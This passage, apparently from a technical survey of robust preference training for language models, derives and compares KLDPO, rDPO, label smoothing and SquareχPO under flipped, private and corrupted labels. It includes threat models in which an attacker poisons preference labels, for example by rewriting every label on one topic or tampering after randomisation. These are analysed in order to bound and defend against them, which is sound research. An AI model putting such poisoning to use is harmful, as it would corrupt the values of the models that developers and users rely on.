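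In another test, a one-billion-parameter Llama model learned from pairs of objectives scored by the reward model ArmoRM. WDPO and KLDPO beat DPO on all five evaluation objectives, including three that were not used in training.

For the largest models, each training pair consisted of the best and worst of ten responses to a prompt, judged by ArmoRM's overall score. The table gives benchmark scores in per cent.

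| Benchmark | 3B: DPO | 3B: WDPO | 3B: KLDPO | 8B: DPO | 8B: KLDPO (τ = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 55 | 62 | 74 | 62 | 75 |
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 45 | 45 | 46 | 50 | 51 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 8 | 6 | 19 | 3 | 22 |
| GPQA (difficult questions) | 24 | 25 | 26 | 29 | 31 |
| MUSR (multistep reasoning) | 36 | 36 | 35 | 44 | 36 |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 30 | 30 | 32 | 33 | 37 |

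KLDPO gained most on instructions and mathematics but lost eight points on MUSR at 8B. WDPO improved clearly only on IFEval, and its second gradient calculation needed too much computation to run at 8B. These scores are weak evidence about preference shift, because exam questions do not represent a new population of users. The comparison also omits the initial models, so we cannot tell whether KLDPO improved the 8B model's mathematics or only harmed it less than DPO did.

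Sahu and Wells trained on ArmoRM preferences and tested on human choices from the HH dataset. They counted how often training increased the model's preference for the response that people had chosen.

| Method | Llama 1B (%) | Llama 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 72.1 ± 1.6 | 72.9 ± 1.4 |
| WDPO | 73.5 ± 1.6 | 74.2 ± 1.5 |
| KLDPO | 74.1 ± 1.5 | 75.4 ± 1.4 |
| REBEL, not robust | 73.8 ± 1.5 | 75.0 ± 1.4 |
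| REBEL with a χ² set | 77.3 ± 1.2 | 78.0 ± 1.1 |

The robust DPO variants gain 1.3 to 2.5 points, not much more than the reported uncertainty. Switching from DPO to ordinary REBEL improves results by about as much, without any robustness.

### Choosing the radius

The standard objection is that nobody knows the right radius in advance, and a large one makes the policy too cautious. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists lower average utility among the limitations of robust DPO, along with the risk that the Wasserstein distance does not match how people judge similarity.

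Robust training can be so cautious that it leaves the reference policy unchanged. Suppose the set contains a population that splits evenly on every pair. Every policy has an average loss of at least log 2 on that population, and the reference policy has a loss of exactly log 2 on every population. The reference policy therefore minimises the worst-case loss.

For KLDPO, this can happen at quite a small radius. The table assumes that data is unlimited and that 73% of annotators prefer A to B, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1. The last column gives the factor by which training multiplies the odds of A over B at β = 0.1.

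| Radius ρ | Lowest share preferring A | Fitted reward difference | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 1.00 | 22,000 |
| 0.01 | 66.7% | 0.69 | 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 58.4% | 0.34 | 30 |
| 0.12 | 50.0% | 0.00 | 1 |

Covering the earlier shift, in which a group grew from 10% to 50% of users, requires a radius of 0.51. If every pair had a 73% majority, a radius that large would prevent any learning. With 95% majorities, learning would stop only at a radius of 0.83.

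Xu and colleagues call the radius a design choice and offer no rule for setting it. In practice, they treat ρ and τ as tuning parameters. They tested two values of each on the one-billion-parameter model, and both values beat DPO on IFEval. But tuning for a particular shift requires some data from the new users, and a developer who has such data could also train on it.

Holding τ constant doesn't hold the radius constant either. In the three-example calculation, τ = 1 corresponds to a KL divergence of 0.28. If training reduced all three losses to a tenth of their values, the same τ would correspond to only 0.003, so the protection would almost disappear as the model fitted the data.

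## Robust DPO: labels flipped at a known rate

KLDPO doesn't distinguish wrong clicks from a minority's real preferences, so it can give extra weight to either. *Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) deals only with wrong clicks. It assumes that people's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and that noise then reverses each label independently, with a known probability γ below one half. Its method, robust DPO (rDPO), changes the loss so that the effects of the reversals cancel on average.

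### How flips bias DPO

If a share p of annotators prefers A to B, the share recorded in the dataset is

$$\tilde p=(1-\gamma)p+\gamma(1-p)=\gamma+(1-2\gamma)p.$$

DPO fits the recorded share p̃, so with unlimited data it estimates the reward difference as log(p̃/(1 − p̃)). At a flip rate of γ = 0.2, p̃ lies between 20% and 80%, so the estimate cannot exceed ln 4 ≈ 1.39.

Label smoothing, a common remedy for flipped labels, increases the bias they cause. Mitchell proposed it for DPO in 2023 under the name conservative DPO. Let m again be the implicit reward of the recorded winner minus that of the loser, and write the DPO loss as ℓ(m) = −log σ(m). Label smoothing replaces this loss with (1 − γ)ℓ(m) + γℓ(−m). On average, this has the same effect as flipping each recorded label again with probability γ. For example, two rounds of flips at γ = 0.2 are equivalent to one round at 0.32.

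| True reward difference | True majority | Recorded majority | DPO estimate | Estimate with label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 57% | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 73% | 64% | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 95% | 77% | 1.22 | 0.68 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 80% | 1.38 | 0.75 |

When the true reward difference between two responses is 1 and β = 0.1, the odds between them should be multiplied by about 22,000. DPO multiplies them by about 300, and DPO with label smoothing multiplies them by about 29.

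Flipping labels preserves the order of the responses, because the recorded share still rises with the true reward difference. But large differences shrink by a greater factor than small ones, so lowering β can't correct them all. If A beats B by 3 and B beats C by 3, the recorded labels imply a difference of 1.22 for each of these pairs, but 1.38 for A over C instead of the sum, 2.44. No reward function fits all three differences, so the recorded labels no longer follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the estimates depend on how often each pair occurs.

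Label smoothing does, however, stop a large network from becoming ever more confident about one label, because its loss has its minimum at a finite margin (ln 4 for a single recorded choice). The loss for label shifts in *TPO* also has its minimum at a finite margin.

### The debiased loss

rDPO subtracts the loss for the reversed order instead of adding it:

$$\hat\ell(m)=\frac{(1-\gamma)\,\ell(m)-\gamma\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\gamma}.$$

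To check that this removes the bias, let m refer to the true order of a pair. The recorded order matches it with probability 1 − γ, so the average loss is

$$\begin{aligned}(1-\gamma)\hat\ell(m)+\gamma\hat\ell(-m)&=\frac{\big[(1-\gamma)^2-\gamma^2\big]\ell(m)+\big[\gamma(1-\gamma)-\gamma(1-\gamma)\big]\ell(-m)}{1-2\gamma}\\&=\ell(m).\end{aligned}$$

The last step uses (1 − γ)² − γ² = 1 − 2γ.

At γ = 0.2, the weights are 1.33 on the recorded order and −0.33 on the reversed order. For a pair with m = 1, the clean loss is 0.313. The debiased loss is −0.020 if the label is correct and 1.647 if it is flipped. Averaged over label flips, it equals the clean loss, since 0.8 × (−0.020) + 0.2 × 1.647 = 0.313.

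However, debiasing the loss increases its variance. For this pair, the loss's two possible values are 1 apart before debiasing and 1.67 apart after. In general, the correction multiplies the variance that comes from the flips by 1/(1 − 2γ)².

| Flip rate γ | Weight on recorded order | Weight on reversed order | Variance multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.13 | −0.13 | 1.6 |
| 0.2 | 1.33 | −0.33 | 2.8 |
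| 0.3 | 1.75 | −0.75 | 6.3 |
| 0.4 | 3.00 | −2.00 | 25 |
| 0.45 | 5.50 | −4.50 | 100 |

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues point out that multiplying the loss by 1 − 2γ keeps the variance bounded. This also shrinks the useful signal by the same factor, so the flipped labels still make the estimate less accurate.

The amount of extra data needed also depends on how strongly people agree about a pair. At γ = 0.2, estimating the reward difference for a single pair as precisely as with clean labels takes 2.8 times as many comparisons if opinion is evenly split, but about 10 times as many if 95% of people prefer the same response. Clean labels vary little when most people agree, so the flips add proportionally more noise.

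Since ℓ(−m) = ℓ(m) + m, both modified losses have a simpler form:

$$\text{label smoothing: }\ \ell(m)+\gamma m,\qquad\text{rDPO: }\ \ell(m)-\frac{\gamma}{1-2\gamma}\,m.$$

Label smoothing penalises a large margin, whereas rDPO rewards it. At a flip rate of γ = 0.2 and a margin of m = 3, the ordinary DPO gradient increases m with a weight of 0.05. The weight is 0.38 with rDPO and −0.15 with label smoothing, so label smoothing reduces the margin.

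The formula also shows that the rDPO loss has no lower bound, which is a weakness. A network that can fit every pair separately can keep reducing the loss by increasing every margin, including those of the flipped pairs. Training therefore needs another constraint, such as a bound on the weights or a limit on the number of training steps.

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues also consider the ordinary likelihood of the noisy labels, −log[(1 − γ)σ(m) + γσ(−m)], and reject it because its average differs from the clean loss. The averages do differ, but when the policy class contains the target, the target still minimises the average noisy loss, because this is maximum likelihood with a correct model of the noise. At γ = 0.2, the loss stays between 0.22 and 1.61, so no single label can dominate. rDPO has the advantage of recovering the clean DPO solution even when the policy class is too small to contain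 the target, though that solution may itself be a bad policy. rDPO's debiasing also works for reward models, and for squared and hinge losses.

### The theorem

The main bound is for log-linear policies with d-dimensional feature vectors of length at most 1 and coefficient vectors of length at most B. It assumes that both responses come from the reference policy, that the policy class contains the regularised optimum π*, and that the reference policy's responses vary in every feature direction. It also assumes that rewards are at most r_max and that training finds the exact minimum of the loss.

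The first step bounds the error in the coefficients. Write ‖v‖²_M for vᵀMv, with Σ̂ the covariance matrix of the feature differences as before. With probability at least 1 − δ, up to constants,

$$\lVert\hat\theta-\theta^\star\rVert_{\hat\Sigma+\lambda I}\;\lesssim\;\frac{1}{s\,\beta(1-2\gamma)}\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}+B\sqrt\lambda,\qquad s=\frac{1}{2+e^{4\beta B}+e^{-4\beta B}}.$$

Here, s is the smallest slope of the logistic curve over the allowed margins. The factor 1 − 2γ appears because, before the loss is divided by 1 − 2γ, flips reduce its curvature but leave the random part of its gradient about the same size.

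The second step converts this error into expected reward. The difference in expected reward between two policies is at most r_max times their total variation distance, which the KL divergence bounds in turn. As in the earlier log-linear proof, the divergence is quadratic in the coefficient error, here weighted by the feature covariance under some policy between π* and π̂. Comparing that covariance with the reference policy's introduces the coverage term

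$$\kappa=\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\,\max_v\frac{v^\top\Sigma_\pi v}{v^\top\Sigma_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}v},$$

where Σ_π is the feature covariance under π. When Σ̂ is invertible, the result is

$$J(\pi^\star)-J(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\;\frac{r_{\max}\sqrt{\kappa}}{s\,\beta(1-2\gamma)}\sqrt{\frac dn}.$$

This gap measures expected reward relative to π*, so it leaves out the shortfall of π* itself. The squared-error argument from the earlier section on log-linear policies bounds the regularised gap by a quantity proportional to 1/((1 − 2γ)²n).

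Flips at γ = 0.2 increase the required sample by a factor of 2.8, and flips at 0.4 by a factor of 25. With d = κ = 10, r_max = 1, β = 0.1 and B = 5 (the smallest radius that can represent a reward difference of 1), a gap of 0.1 requires about 45 million comparisons even with clean labels, and 126 million at γ = 0.2. These figures use the theorem's factor √(κ/2) and ignore the other constants. The same correction applies to labels privatised by randomised response, for which 1/(1 − 2γ) equals the privacy factor c(ε).

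### Three criticisms

Zhou and colleagues criticise these results, saying that the gap shrinks only as n^(−1/4) for linear models, that the bound depends on all-policy concentrability, and that the gap does not vanish for general function classes.

The first is accurate for the general form of the bound. To compare Σ̂ with the true covariance, the theorem sets λ to at least order √(d/n), so the term B√λ shrinks no faster than n^(−1/4). In the abstract, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues quote only the faster n^(−1/2) rate, assuming good feature coverage. The paper derives this rate for invertible Σ̂, and the coverage assumption makes Σ̂ invertible with high probability once the sample is large enough. Under that assumption, the slow rate mainly describes small samples. The concentration inequality in the paper can require a sample of order d³ log d, but a sharper standard inequality reduces this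 to about d log d when the features are well spread.

The second criticism is correct, because κ is a maximum over the whole policy class. The proof needs coverage only for policies between π* and π̂, but nobody knows π̂ in advance. Still, this coverage condition is weaker than a bound on π/π_ref. A response that the reference policy almost never gives does not make κ large if its features resemble those of common responses, and Ray Chowdhury and colleagues note that κ can be of order d.

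The original paper concedes the third point. For neural policies, the coefficient bound contains an extra term of order

$$B\sqrt{\frac{\alpha_2}{s\,\beta(1-2\gamma)}+\alpha_1\alpha_2B},$$

where α₁ and α₂ limit the first and second derivatives of the network's scores with respect to its weights. This term does not depend on n. With scores of at most 1, B = α₁ = 1, α₂ = 0.1, β = 0.1 and γ = 0.2, it is about 2.7, while no two coefficient vectors in the class are more than 2 apart.

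This does not prove that rDPO fails for general classes. If the class is finite, contains π* and has bounded margins, a standard argument shows that the average debiased loss approaches the clean loss for all policies at once. The learned preference probabilities then converge to the true ones, and the gap vanishes under global coverage. The simplest version of this argument gives a rate of n^(−1/4). Zhou and colleagues prove a faster rate of n^(−1/2) with only single-policy coverage, but they use a different loss and the χPO penalty.

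### Experiments

The first experiment used film reviews from IMDb. A GPT-2 Large model continued the first 20 tokens of each review, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues kept pairs whose rewards differed by more than 0.1, flipped 40% of the labels and trained on 10,000 pairs. The table gives the mean reward of the new reviews.

| Method | 200 steps | 400 steps | 1,000 steps |
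|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clean labels | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| DPO | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| DPO with label smoothing | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| IPO | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| SLiC (hinge loss) | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| rDPO | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

With reinforcement learning on a learned reward model, the ordinary loss gave 0.78, label smoothing 0.87 and the debiased loss 0.94, compared with 0.99 on clean labels. Smoothing helped in this setting, although it did not help DPO by the end of training.

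The IMDb test suits rDPO in two ways. Before the flips, the review with the higher reward always won, so a larger margin was always better and rDPO could not score worse by pushing margins too far. Training also lasted only 1.6 passes over the data, so the model had little time to memorise flipped labels.

The flip rate in Anthropic's HH dialogues was unknown. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tried rates from 0.1 to 0.4, and 0.1 gave the largest improvement over the supervised model in win rate against the dataset's preferred responses.

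| Method | GPT-2 Large (%) | Llama 2, 7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 22.2 | 45.8 |
| DPO with label smoothing, 0.1 | 18.3 | 39.2 |
| rDPO, 0.1 | 24.3 | 51.2 |

### When the assumed rate is wrong

The paper does not test a wrong rate against a known true one, but the effect is easy to calculate. If the true rate is γ and the developer assumes g, then with unlimited data rDPO fits a preference probability q that satisfies

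$$q-\tfrac12=\frac{1-2\gamma}{1-2g}\,\big(p-\tfrac12\big).$$

If g is too low, rDPO only partly corrects for the flipped labels. If g is too high, rDPO overstates the majority preference, and q can exceed 1, in which case no finite margin minimises the loss. The table shows the fitted reward difference when the true flip rate is 0.2.

| Assumed rate | True difference 1 | True difference 3 |
|---|---|---|
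| 0 (DPO) | 0.57 | 1.22 |
| 0.1 | 0.72 | 1.65 |
| 0.2 (correct) | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | No limit |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | No limit |
| 0.4 | No limit | No limit |

Underestimating the flip rate is therefore safer, since the result still improves on DPO. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues recommend choosing the rate by cross-validation. If the flips are independent of the pair, accuracy on noisy held-out labels ranks candidate policies correctly, because it equals γ + (1 − 2γ)A, where A is the clean accuracy. However, accuracy depends only on the order of the two responses, while a wrong rate mainly distorts the size of the difference between them.

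### Stopping before the noise matters

Ordinary DPO can tolerate many flipped labels if training stops early and the goal is only to order responses correctly. Im and Li (2025) prove this in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* for a family of losses that includes DPO, IPO and SLiC. They measure the share of new pairs that the trained model orders incorrectly, so their result does not bound expected reward.

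Im and Li consider two kinds of noise. In the first, labels are flipped at random. In the second, annotators choose the better response with probability σ(Δ/ω), where Δ is the reward difference, so mistakes are more common on close pairs. A larger ω makes the choices more random. rDPO's correction would be wrong for this second kind of noise, because it assumes the same flip rate for every pair. Im and Li convert ω into an equivalent flip rate and obtain nearly the same theorem.

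The data model is much simpler than real dialogue. Every prompt has the same two one-token responses. The first response is preferred for half of the prompts and the second for the other half. The network represents each prompt as a vector of length 1. The vectors in each half cluster around their own mean direction, following a von Mises–Fisher distribution (roughly, a bell curve on a sphere). A parameter k measures how tight the clusters are.

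At the start of training, every margin is zero, so every pair has the same weight in the gradient. The first step moves the decision boundary according to the difference between the average vectors of the two labelled groups. On average, flips multiply this difference by 1 − 2γ, which shortens it without changing its direction. The boundary is therefore still right if the shortened difference is large compared with the sampling error. The theorem limits the training time so that the weights stay nearly equal and the loss stays within a constant factor of its initial value.

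With N pairs and vectors of dimension D, the share of wrong orderings is then at most

$$c\,\exp\left(-\frac{Dk^2}{5(2+k)}\right)\quad\text{if}\quad\gamma\le\frac12-O\left(\frac{2+k}{k}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}\right),$$

with probability at least about 1 − 4/N. The first bound does not contain γ, so within the permitted range more noise does not weaken the guarantee. The angle between the two mean directions must also be large enough. A supporting lemma gives 3/2 as the constant in the condition on γ, which leads to these limits:

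| Pairs | Highest flip rate, k = 1 | Highest flip rate, k = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 13% | No guarantee |
| 10,000 | 36% | 9% |
| 100,000 | 45% | 36% |

For loosely clustered data, the required sample size grows at least as fast as 1/(k²(1 − 2γ)²), up to logarithms. The dependence on γ is the same as in rDPO's theorem, although here the loss needs no correction. As γ approaches one half, the error rises roughly linearly to 50%. This follows because reversing every label reverses every margin, which makes the average errors at γ and 1 − γ add up to 1.

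Im and Li tested the prediction by fully fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B for two epochs on Anthropic's sets of statements about model behaviour. They chose these sets for their fairly clean labels, and cite estimates that more than 25% of the labels in HH are noisy. rDPO worked best on HH with a rate of 0.1, so a tuned rate may be a poor estimate of the actual noise. Accuracy stayed high up to a higher flip rate on a behaviour whose two groups of prompts were 18.3 units apart on average than on one whose groups were 5.1 units apart. Separation also depends on the model. The instruction-tuned version had the largest separation and was the most robust, while a 3-billion-parameter model had the smallest and was the least robust.

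They suggest measuring the separation before training and, when it is low, using a noise-aware method such as Dr. DPO, from *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025). The experiments support separation as a rough guide, but it is unclear whether real data satisfy the theorem's conditions. The network's vectors did have nearly equal lengths, averaging 140, and a cosine similarity of 0.96 with their group's mean. But at that length, separations of 5.1 and 18.3 correspond to angles of only about 2° and 8° between the two means, and the informal theorem gives no minimum angle.

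## SquareχPO: private and corrupted labels together

rDPO needs to know how often labels flip, and with human annotators nobody knows this exactly. With randomised response, the developer sets the flip rate, so the correction uses the right number from the start. SquareχPO, the method that Zhou and colleagues propose, handles randomised labels together with a second kind of error whose rate nobody knows, such as careless clicks or deliberate poisoning. It keeps the χPO penalty, so the data need to cover only one good policy.

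### The cost of randomised response

Write y = 1 if the annotator prefers the first response and y = −1 otherwise. Under randomised response, the average of the reported label ỹ is

$$\mathbb E[\tilde y\mid y]=\left(\frac{e^\varepsilon}{1+e^\varepsilon}-\frac{1}{1+e^\varepsilon}\right)y=\frac{e^\varepsilon-1}{e^\varepsilon+1}\,y=\frac{y}{c(\varepsilon)}.$$

Multiplying each reported label by c(ε) removes the bias. But the rescaled label is either c(ε) or −c(ε), so its mean square is c(ε)² instead of 1. When opinion on a pair is evenly split, an equally precise estimate therefore takes c(ε)² times as many comparisons.

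| ε | Labels reversed | c(ε) | c(ε)², increase in sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 20.0 | 401 |
| 0.5 | 37.8% | 4.08 | 16.7 |
| 1 | 26.9% | 2.16 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 11.9% | 1.31 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 4.7% | 1.10 | 1.2 |

At ε = 0.5, 100,000 private comparisons are about as informative as 6,000 clean ones. For small ε, c(ε) is close to 2/ε, so halving ε quadruples the data needed.

Replacing randomised response with another ε-private mechanism would not help. *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (Weng, He and Zhou, 2026) cites a result that any ε-private mechanism for a binary label is equivalent to randomised response followed by further processing.

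### Corruption before or after privacy

Under Huber corruption, each label independently comes from the distribution (1 − α)G + αB. G is the annotator's true preference distribution, and B is an arbitrary distribution that an attacker may choose separately for each pair. The developer knows neither B nor α.

Labels can be corrupted before or after the privacy software randomises them. An annotator may click carelessly or lie, so that the software randomises a false label. Or someone may tamper with the randomised labels, for example by editing the stored dataset or sending forged reports that bypass the software.

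Tampering after randomisation does much more damage. Suppose that 73% of annotators prefer A to B, a reward difference of 1, and that every bad label favours B. With ε = 0.5 and unlimited data, rescaling the labels by c(ε) leads to these estimates:

| α | Estimated difference, corruption then privacy | Estimated difference, privacy then corruption |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.48 |
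| 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.02 |
| 0.15 | 0.50 | −0.45 |

Randomisation shrinks the majority's margin among the uncorrupted labels to about a quarter of its size. If corruption happens before randomisation, the corrupted labels' influence shrinks by the same factor, and rescaling restores both. Labels corrupted after randomisation keep their full influence, which rescaling then multiplies by 4.08. In this example, just over 10% of corrupted labels reverses the majority if corruption comes last, compared with about 32% if it comes first.

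When corruption happens at both points, the bounds below simply add up.

### The analysis for linear models

*A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* covers both orders for RLHF with a linear reward and for DPO with log-linear policies. Both methods reduce to the logistic regression on feature differences described earlier, with true coefficient vector w. For RLHF, w contains the reward coefficients, and for DPO it is β(θ* − θ_ref). A single analysis of how privacy and corruption affect the estimate ŵ therefore covers both methods, and a separate argument for each converts the error in ŵ into lost reward.

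For RLHF, the simplest version always gives the response with the highest estimated reward. Its suboptimality gap is at most 2‖ŵ − w‖. To see why, let φ_best and φ_chosen be the feature vectors of the best response and the one that the policy gives. The chosen response has at least as high an estimated reward, so

$$w^\top(\phi_{\mathrm{best}}-\phi_{\mathrm{chosen}})\le(w-\hat w)^\top(\phi_{\mathrm{best}}-\phi_{\mathrm{chosen}})\le2\lVert\hat w-w\rVert,$$

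where the last step uses the fact that feature vectors have length at most 1.

This bound requires an accurate estimate in every direction. A pessimistic version needs less. It builds a confidence set around ŵ, with radius Γ in the norm given by Σ̂ + λI, and picks the policy with the best worst-case advantage over a reference policy. Comparisons only reveal differences in reward, which is why the objective measures an advantage instead of a reward level. The gap is then at most

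$$2\Gamma\,\big\lVert\mathbb E[\phi(\pi_c)-\phi(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})]\big\rVert_{(\hat\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}},$$

where φ(π) is the average feature vector under π. The second factor is small when the data vary in the directions that separate the comparison policy from the reference. Directions in which only other policies differ don't matter.

The linear analysis allows a stronger attacker than the Huber model does, one who can inspect the whole dataset and then set the labels of up to αn records. With α = 0.05, the attacker could pick a topic that accounts for 5% of the prompts and rewrite every label on it. Under Huber corruption, only about one label in twenty on that topic would be corrupted.

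Zhou and colleagues report that the corruption term in the linear analysis is c(ε)√α when labels are corrupted after being privatised. At α = 0.05 and ε = 0.5, this term is 0.91 before multiplying by any other factors.

### Squared error on the predicted probability

SquareχPO drops the assumption of linearity and changes one line of χPO, the loss. Let p_i(π) be the probability that policy π implies for the first response winning comparison i:

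$$p_i(\pi)=\sigma\Big(\mathrm{clip}_{2R_{\max}}\big[\beta\varphi(u_i^1)-\beta\varphi(u_i^0)\big]\Big),\qquad\varphi(u)=u+\log u,$$

where u_i^1 and u_i^0 are the probability ratios π/π_ref for the first and second responses. If z_i is the recorded label, coded as 1 or −1, SquareχPO minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^n\big[2p_i(\pi)-1-c(\varepsilon)z_i\big]^2.$$

Without privacy, c(ε) is 1 and each term is four times the Brier score used in forecasting, (p − z)², with z coded as 0 or 1. At ε = 0.5, the rescaled label is ±4.08, which 2p − 1 cannot equal. The fit is still unbiased, because the best fit under squared error depends only on the average of the labels, and the rescaled labels have the right average.

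A squared error on probabilities limits the harm from a single bad label. Suppose a policy correctly gives A a 98% chance of beating B, but the recorded winner is B. The log loss for this record is 3.9 and would grow without limit as the policy became more confident. The Brier score is 0.96 and can't exceed 1. The bad label also has a weaker effect on the policy's update under the Brier score, whose derivative with respect to the margin is 0.04, compared with 0.98 for the log loss. IPO also uses a squared error, but applies it to the implicit reward difference, which is unbounded.

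The weak pull also means that a confidently wrong policy gets almost no correction from a good label, so training may stall. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that training finds the exact minimum.

### The regression lemma and the main theorem

The proof treats preference learning as least-squares regression. Write h(x) for the predicted value of 2p − 1 on a pair x, h* for the true value and ĥ for the fitted one. The regression lemma that Zhou and colleagues prove bounds the mean squared error with probability at least 1 − δ, up to constants:

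$$\mathbb E\big[(\hat h-h^\star)^2\big]\lesssim c(\varepsilon)^2\,\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}+\begin{cases}\alpha&\text{corruption then privacy}\\c(\varepsilon)\,\alpha&\text{privacy then corruption.}\end{cases}$$

The argument starts from the fact that ĥ's loss on the recorded data is no higher than that of h*. For a fixed h, the expected loss exceeds that of h* by the squared error plus a term due to corruption. The privacy noise averages out because it is independent of everything else.

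Freedman's inequality bounds the difference between the sample average of this excess and its expectation. The bound depends on the variance of the excess, which is at most of order c(ε)² times the squared error. The variance therefore shrinks with the error, which makes the statistical term of order 1/n instead of 1/√n. A union bound over all |Π| policies adds the logarithm. The corruption term is at most of order α because both predictions lie between −1 and 1.

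Two steps lead from the lemma to a policy. The slope of the logistic curve converts errors in probability into errors in reward differences, at a cost of order exp(2R_max). The cancellation argument for χPO then turns that into a suboptimality gap. Under the same realisability and boundedness conditions as for χPO, and with a suitable β,

$$J(\pi_c)-J(\hat\pi)\lesssim\kappa\left(c(\varepsilon)\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}+\sqrt\alpha\right),\qquad\kappa=e^{2R_{\max}}\frac{V_{\max}}{R_{\max}}\sqrt{C^{\pi_c}},$$

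when corruption comes first. When privacy comes first, √(c(ε)α) replaces √α. More comparisons shrink only the first term in the brackets, so the gap no longer goes to zero.

The loss does not depend on α or the order of the two steps, but the suitable β does. In the proof, β is proportional to the estimation error, which includes the corruption, and also depends on C for the comparison policy. Setting β four times too high or too low raises the bound by about two thirds. A developer who assumed clean labels would lower β in proportion to 1/√n, and with enough data β would become far too small.

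### A smaller corruption term

Weng and colleagues prove a better bound for the same algorithm that replaces √α with α and √(c(ε)α) with c(ε)α. Zhou and colleagues had said they expected such an improvement to be possible under Huber corruption.

The reason is easiest to see with unlimited data. Let F(x) be the average rescaled label on pair x, and let b = F − h* be the shift due to corruption. If corruption comes first, |b| is at most 2α, because a fraction α of labels can each move by at most 2. The fitted ĥ is the closest function to F in the class, so it is at least as close as h*. Expanding the squares gives

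$$\mathbb E\big[(\hat h-h^\star)^2\big]\le2\,\mathbb E\big[b\,(\hat h-h^\star)\big]\le4\alpha\,\mathbb E\big|\hat h-h^\star\big|.$$

The original proof uses |ĥ − h*| ≤ 2 to bound the squared error by 8α. But the right-hand side of the inequality also shrinks with the error. If e is the root-mean-square error, the inequality implies e² ≤ 4αe, so e ≤ 4α. At α = 0.05, the bound on e falls from 0.63 to 0.20. If labels are corrupted after privatisation, rescaling makes the largest shift 2c(ε)α, and the same steps give e ≤ 4c(ε)α.

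The table compares the corruption terms at α = 0.05 and ε = 0.5, without constants or the factor κ.

| Order | Earlier term | Value | Improved term | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption then privacy | √α | 0.22 | α | 0.05 |
| Privacy then corruption | √(c(ε)α) | 0.45 | c(ε)α | 0.20 |

However, the factor κ is large: 14.8 if R_max = V_max = 1 and C = 4. The improved terms then contribute 0.74 to the gap when corruption comes first and 3.0 when it comes last, on a reward scale from 0 to 1. So for this example, even the improved bound guarantees very little in the first case and nothing in the second. The improvement is more useful at low corruption. At α = 0.001 with corruption first, it reduces the contribution from 0.47 to 0.015.

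These terms also show when to stop collecting data. With log(|Π|/δ) = 1,000, the statistical term falls to the level of the corruption term at 6.7 million comparisons if corruption comes first, and at 400,000 if it comes last. The second figure does not depend on ε, because c(ε) multiplies both terms when corruption comes last.

By the same calculation, the attacker in the linear analysis is harder to resist. Rewriting every label on one topic makes b as large as 2 on 5% of the pairs and zero elsewhere. The root-mean-square shift is then of order √α instead of α, or c(ε)√α if the attack comes after randomisation. The prediction error can be that large because a flexible class can fit the false preferences on that topic without losing accuracy elsewhere. For general policy classes, Weng and colleagues list guarantees against such adaptive attackers as an open problem.

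### Why no method can remove the corruption term

Corruption can make two different populations produce identical data. Suppose that in one population opinion is evenly split between A and B, and in the other 55.3% prefer A. With α = 0.05, an attacker can make all the bad labels favour A in the first population and B in the second. The recorded share for A is then 52.5% in both:

$$0.95\times0.500+0.05=0.95\times0.553=0.525.$$

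No algorithm can tell them apart, however many labels it sees.

If randomisation at ε = 0.5 comes before corruption, the attacker can hide a much larger difference between populations. Randomisation turns a 71.5% majority for A into 55.3% and leaves an even split at 50%. The attacker can then make the two datasets identical in the same way, which hides a difference of 21.5 percentage points instead of 5.3, an increase by a factor of c(ε).

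Weng and colleagues take their formal lower bounds from Zhou and Zhang, who study estimating an average from private and corrupted data. The error is at least of order c(ε)/√n + α when corruption comes first and c(ε)/√n + c(ε)α when it comes last. Estimating an average is regression with one constant feature, so these bounds also apply to the regression lemma.

The lower bounds for the suboptimality gap come from those for multi-armed bandits, where a learner picks from a fixed set of actions after seeing past rewards. Preference learning is at least as hard, since a comparison gives less information than the rewards themselves. These results confirm how the gap depends on n, ε and α, but they do not show that the factor κ is necessary, and κ accounts for most of the size of the bound in the example above.

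### Maximum likelihood is enough for privacy

Earlier work on private reward models proved only a slow rate for maximum likelihood on the randomised labels and designed a debiased loss instead. rDPO and the linear analysis use the same kind of loss. Weng and colleagues show that the slow rate came from the proof and that maximum likelihood does as well as the debiased loss.

Their method, PrivχPO, keeps χPO's log loss but applies it to the probability of the reported label. Let γ = 1/(1 + e^ε), and let q_i(π) be the probability that policy π implies for the reported winner really being the preferred response. PrivχPO maximises

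$$\sum_{i=1}^n\log\big[(1-2\gamma)\,q_i(\pi)+\gamma\big].$$

For example, if a policy implies a 90% chance that a response is preferred, then at ε = 0.5 it implies a 59.8% chance that the response is reported as the winner.

The proof is short. The randomised labels follow a correctly specified model, so the standard result for maximum likelihood applies to them directly. It bounds the average squared error in the probabilities of the reported labels by order log(|Π|/δ)/n. Any error in the clean probabilities is c(ε) times as large as the corresponding error in the reported ones, so the squared error grows by c(ε)². The χPO argument then gives

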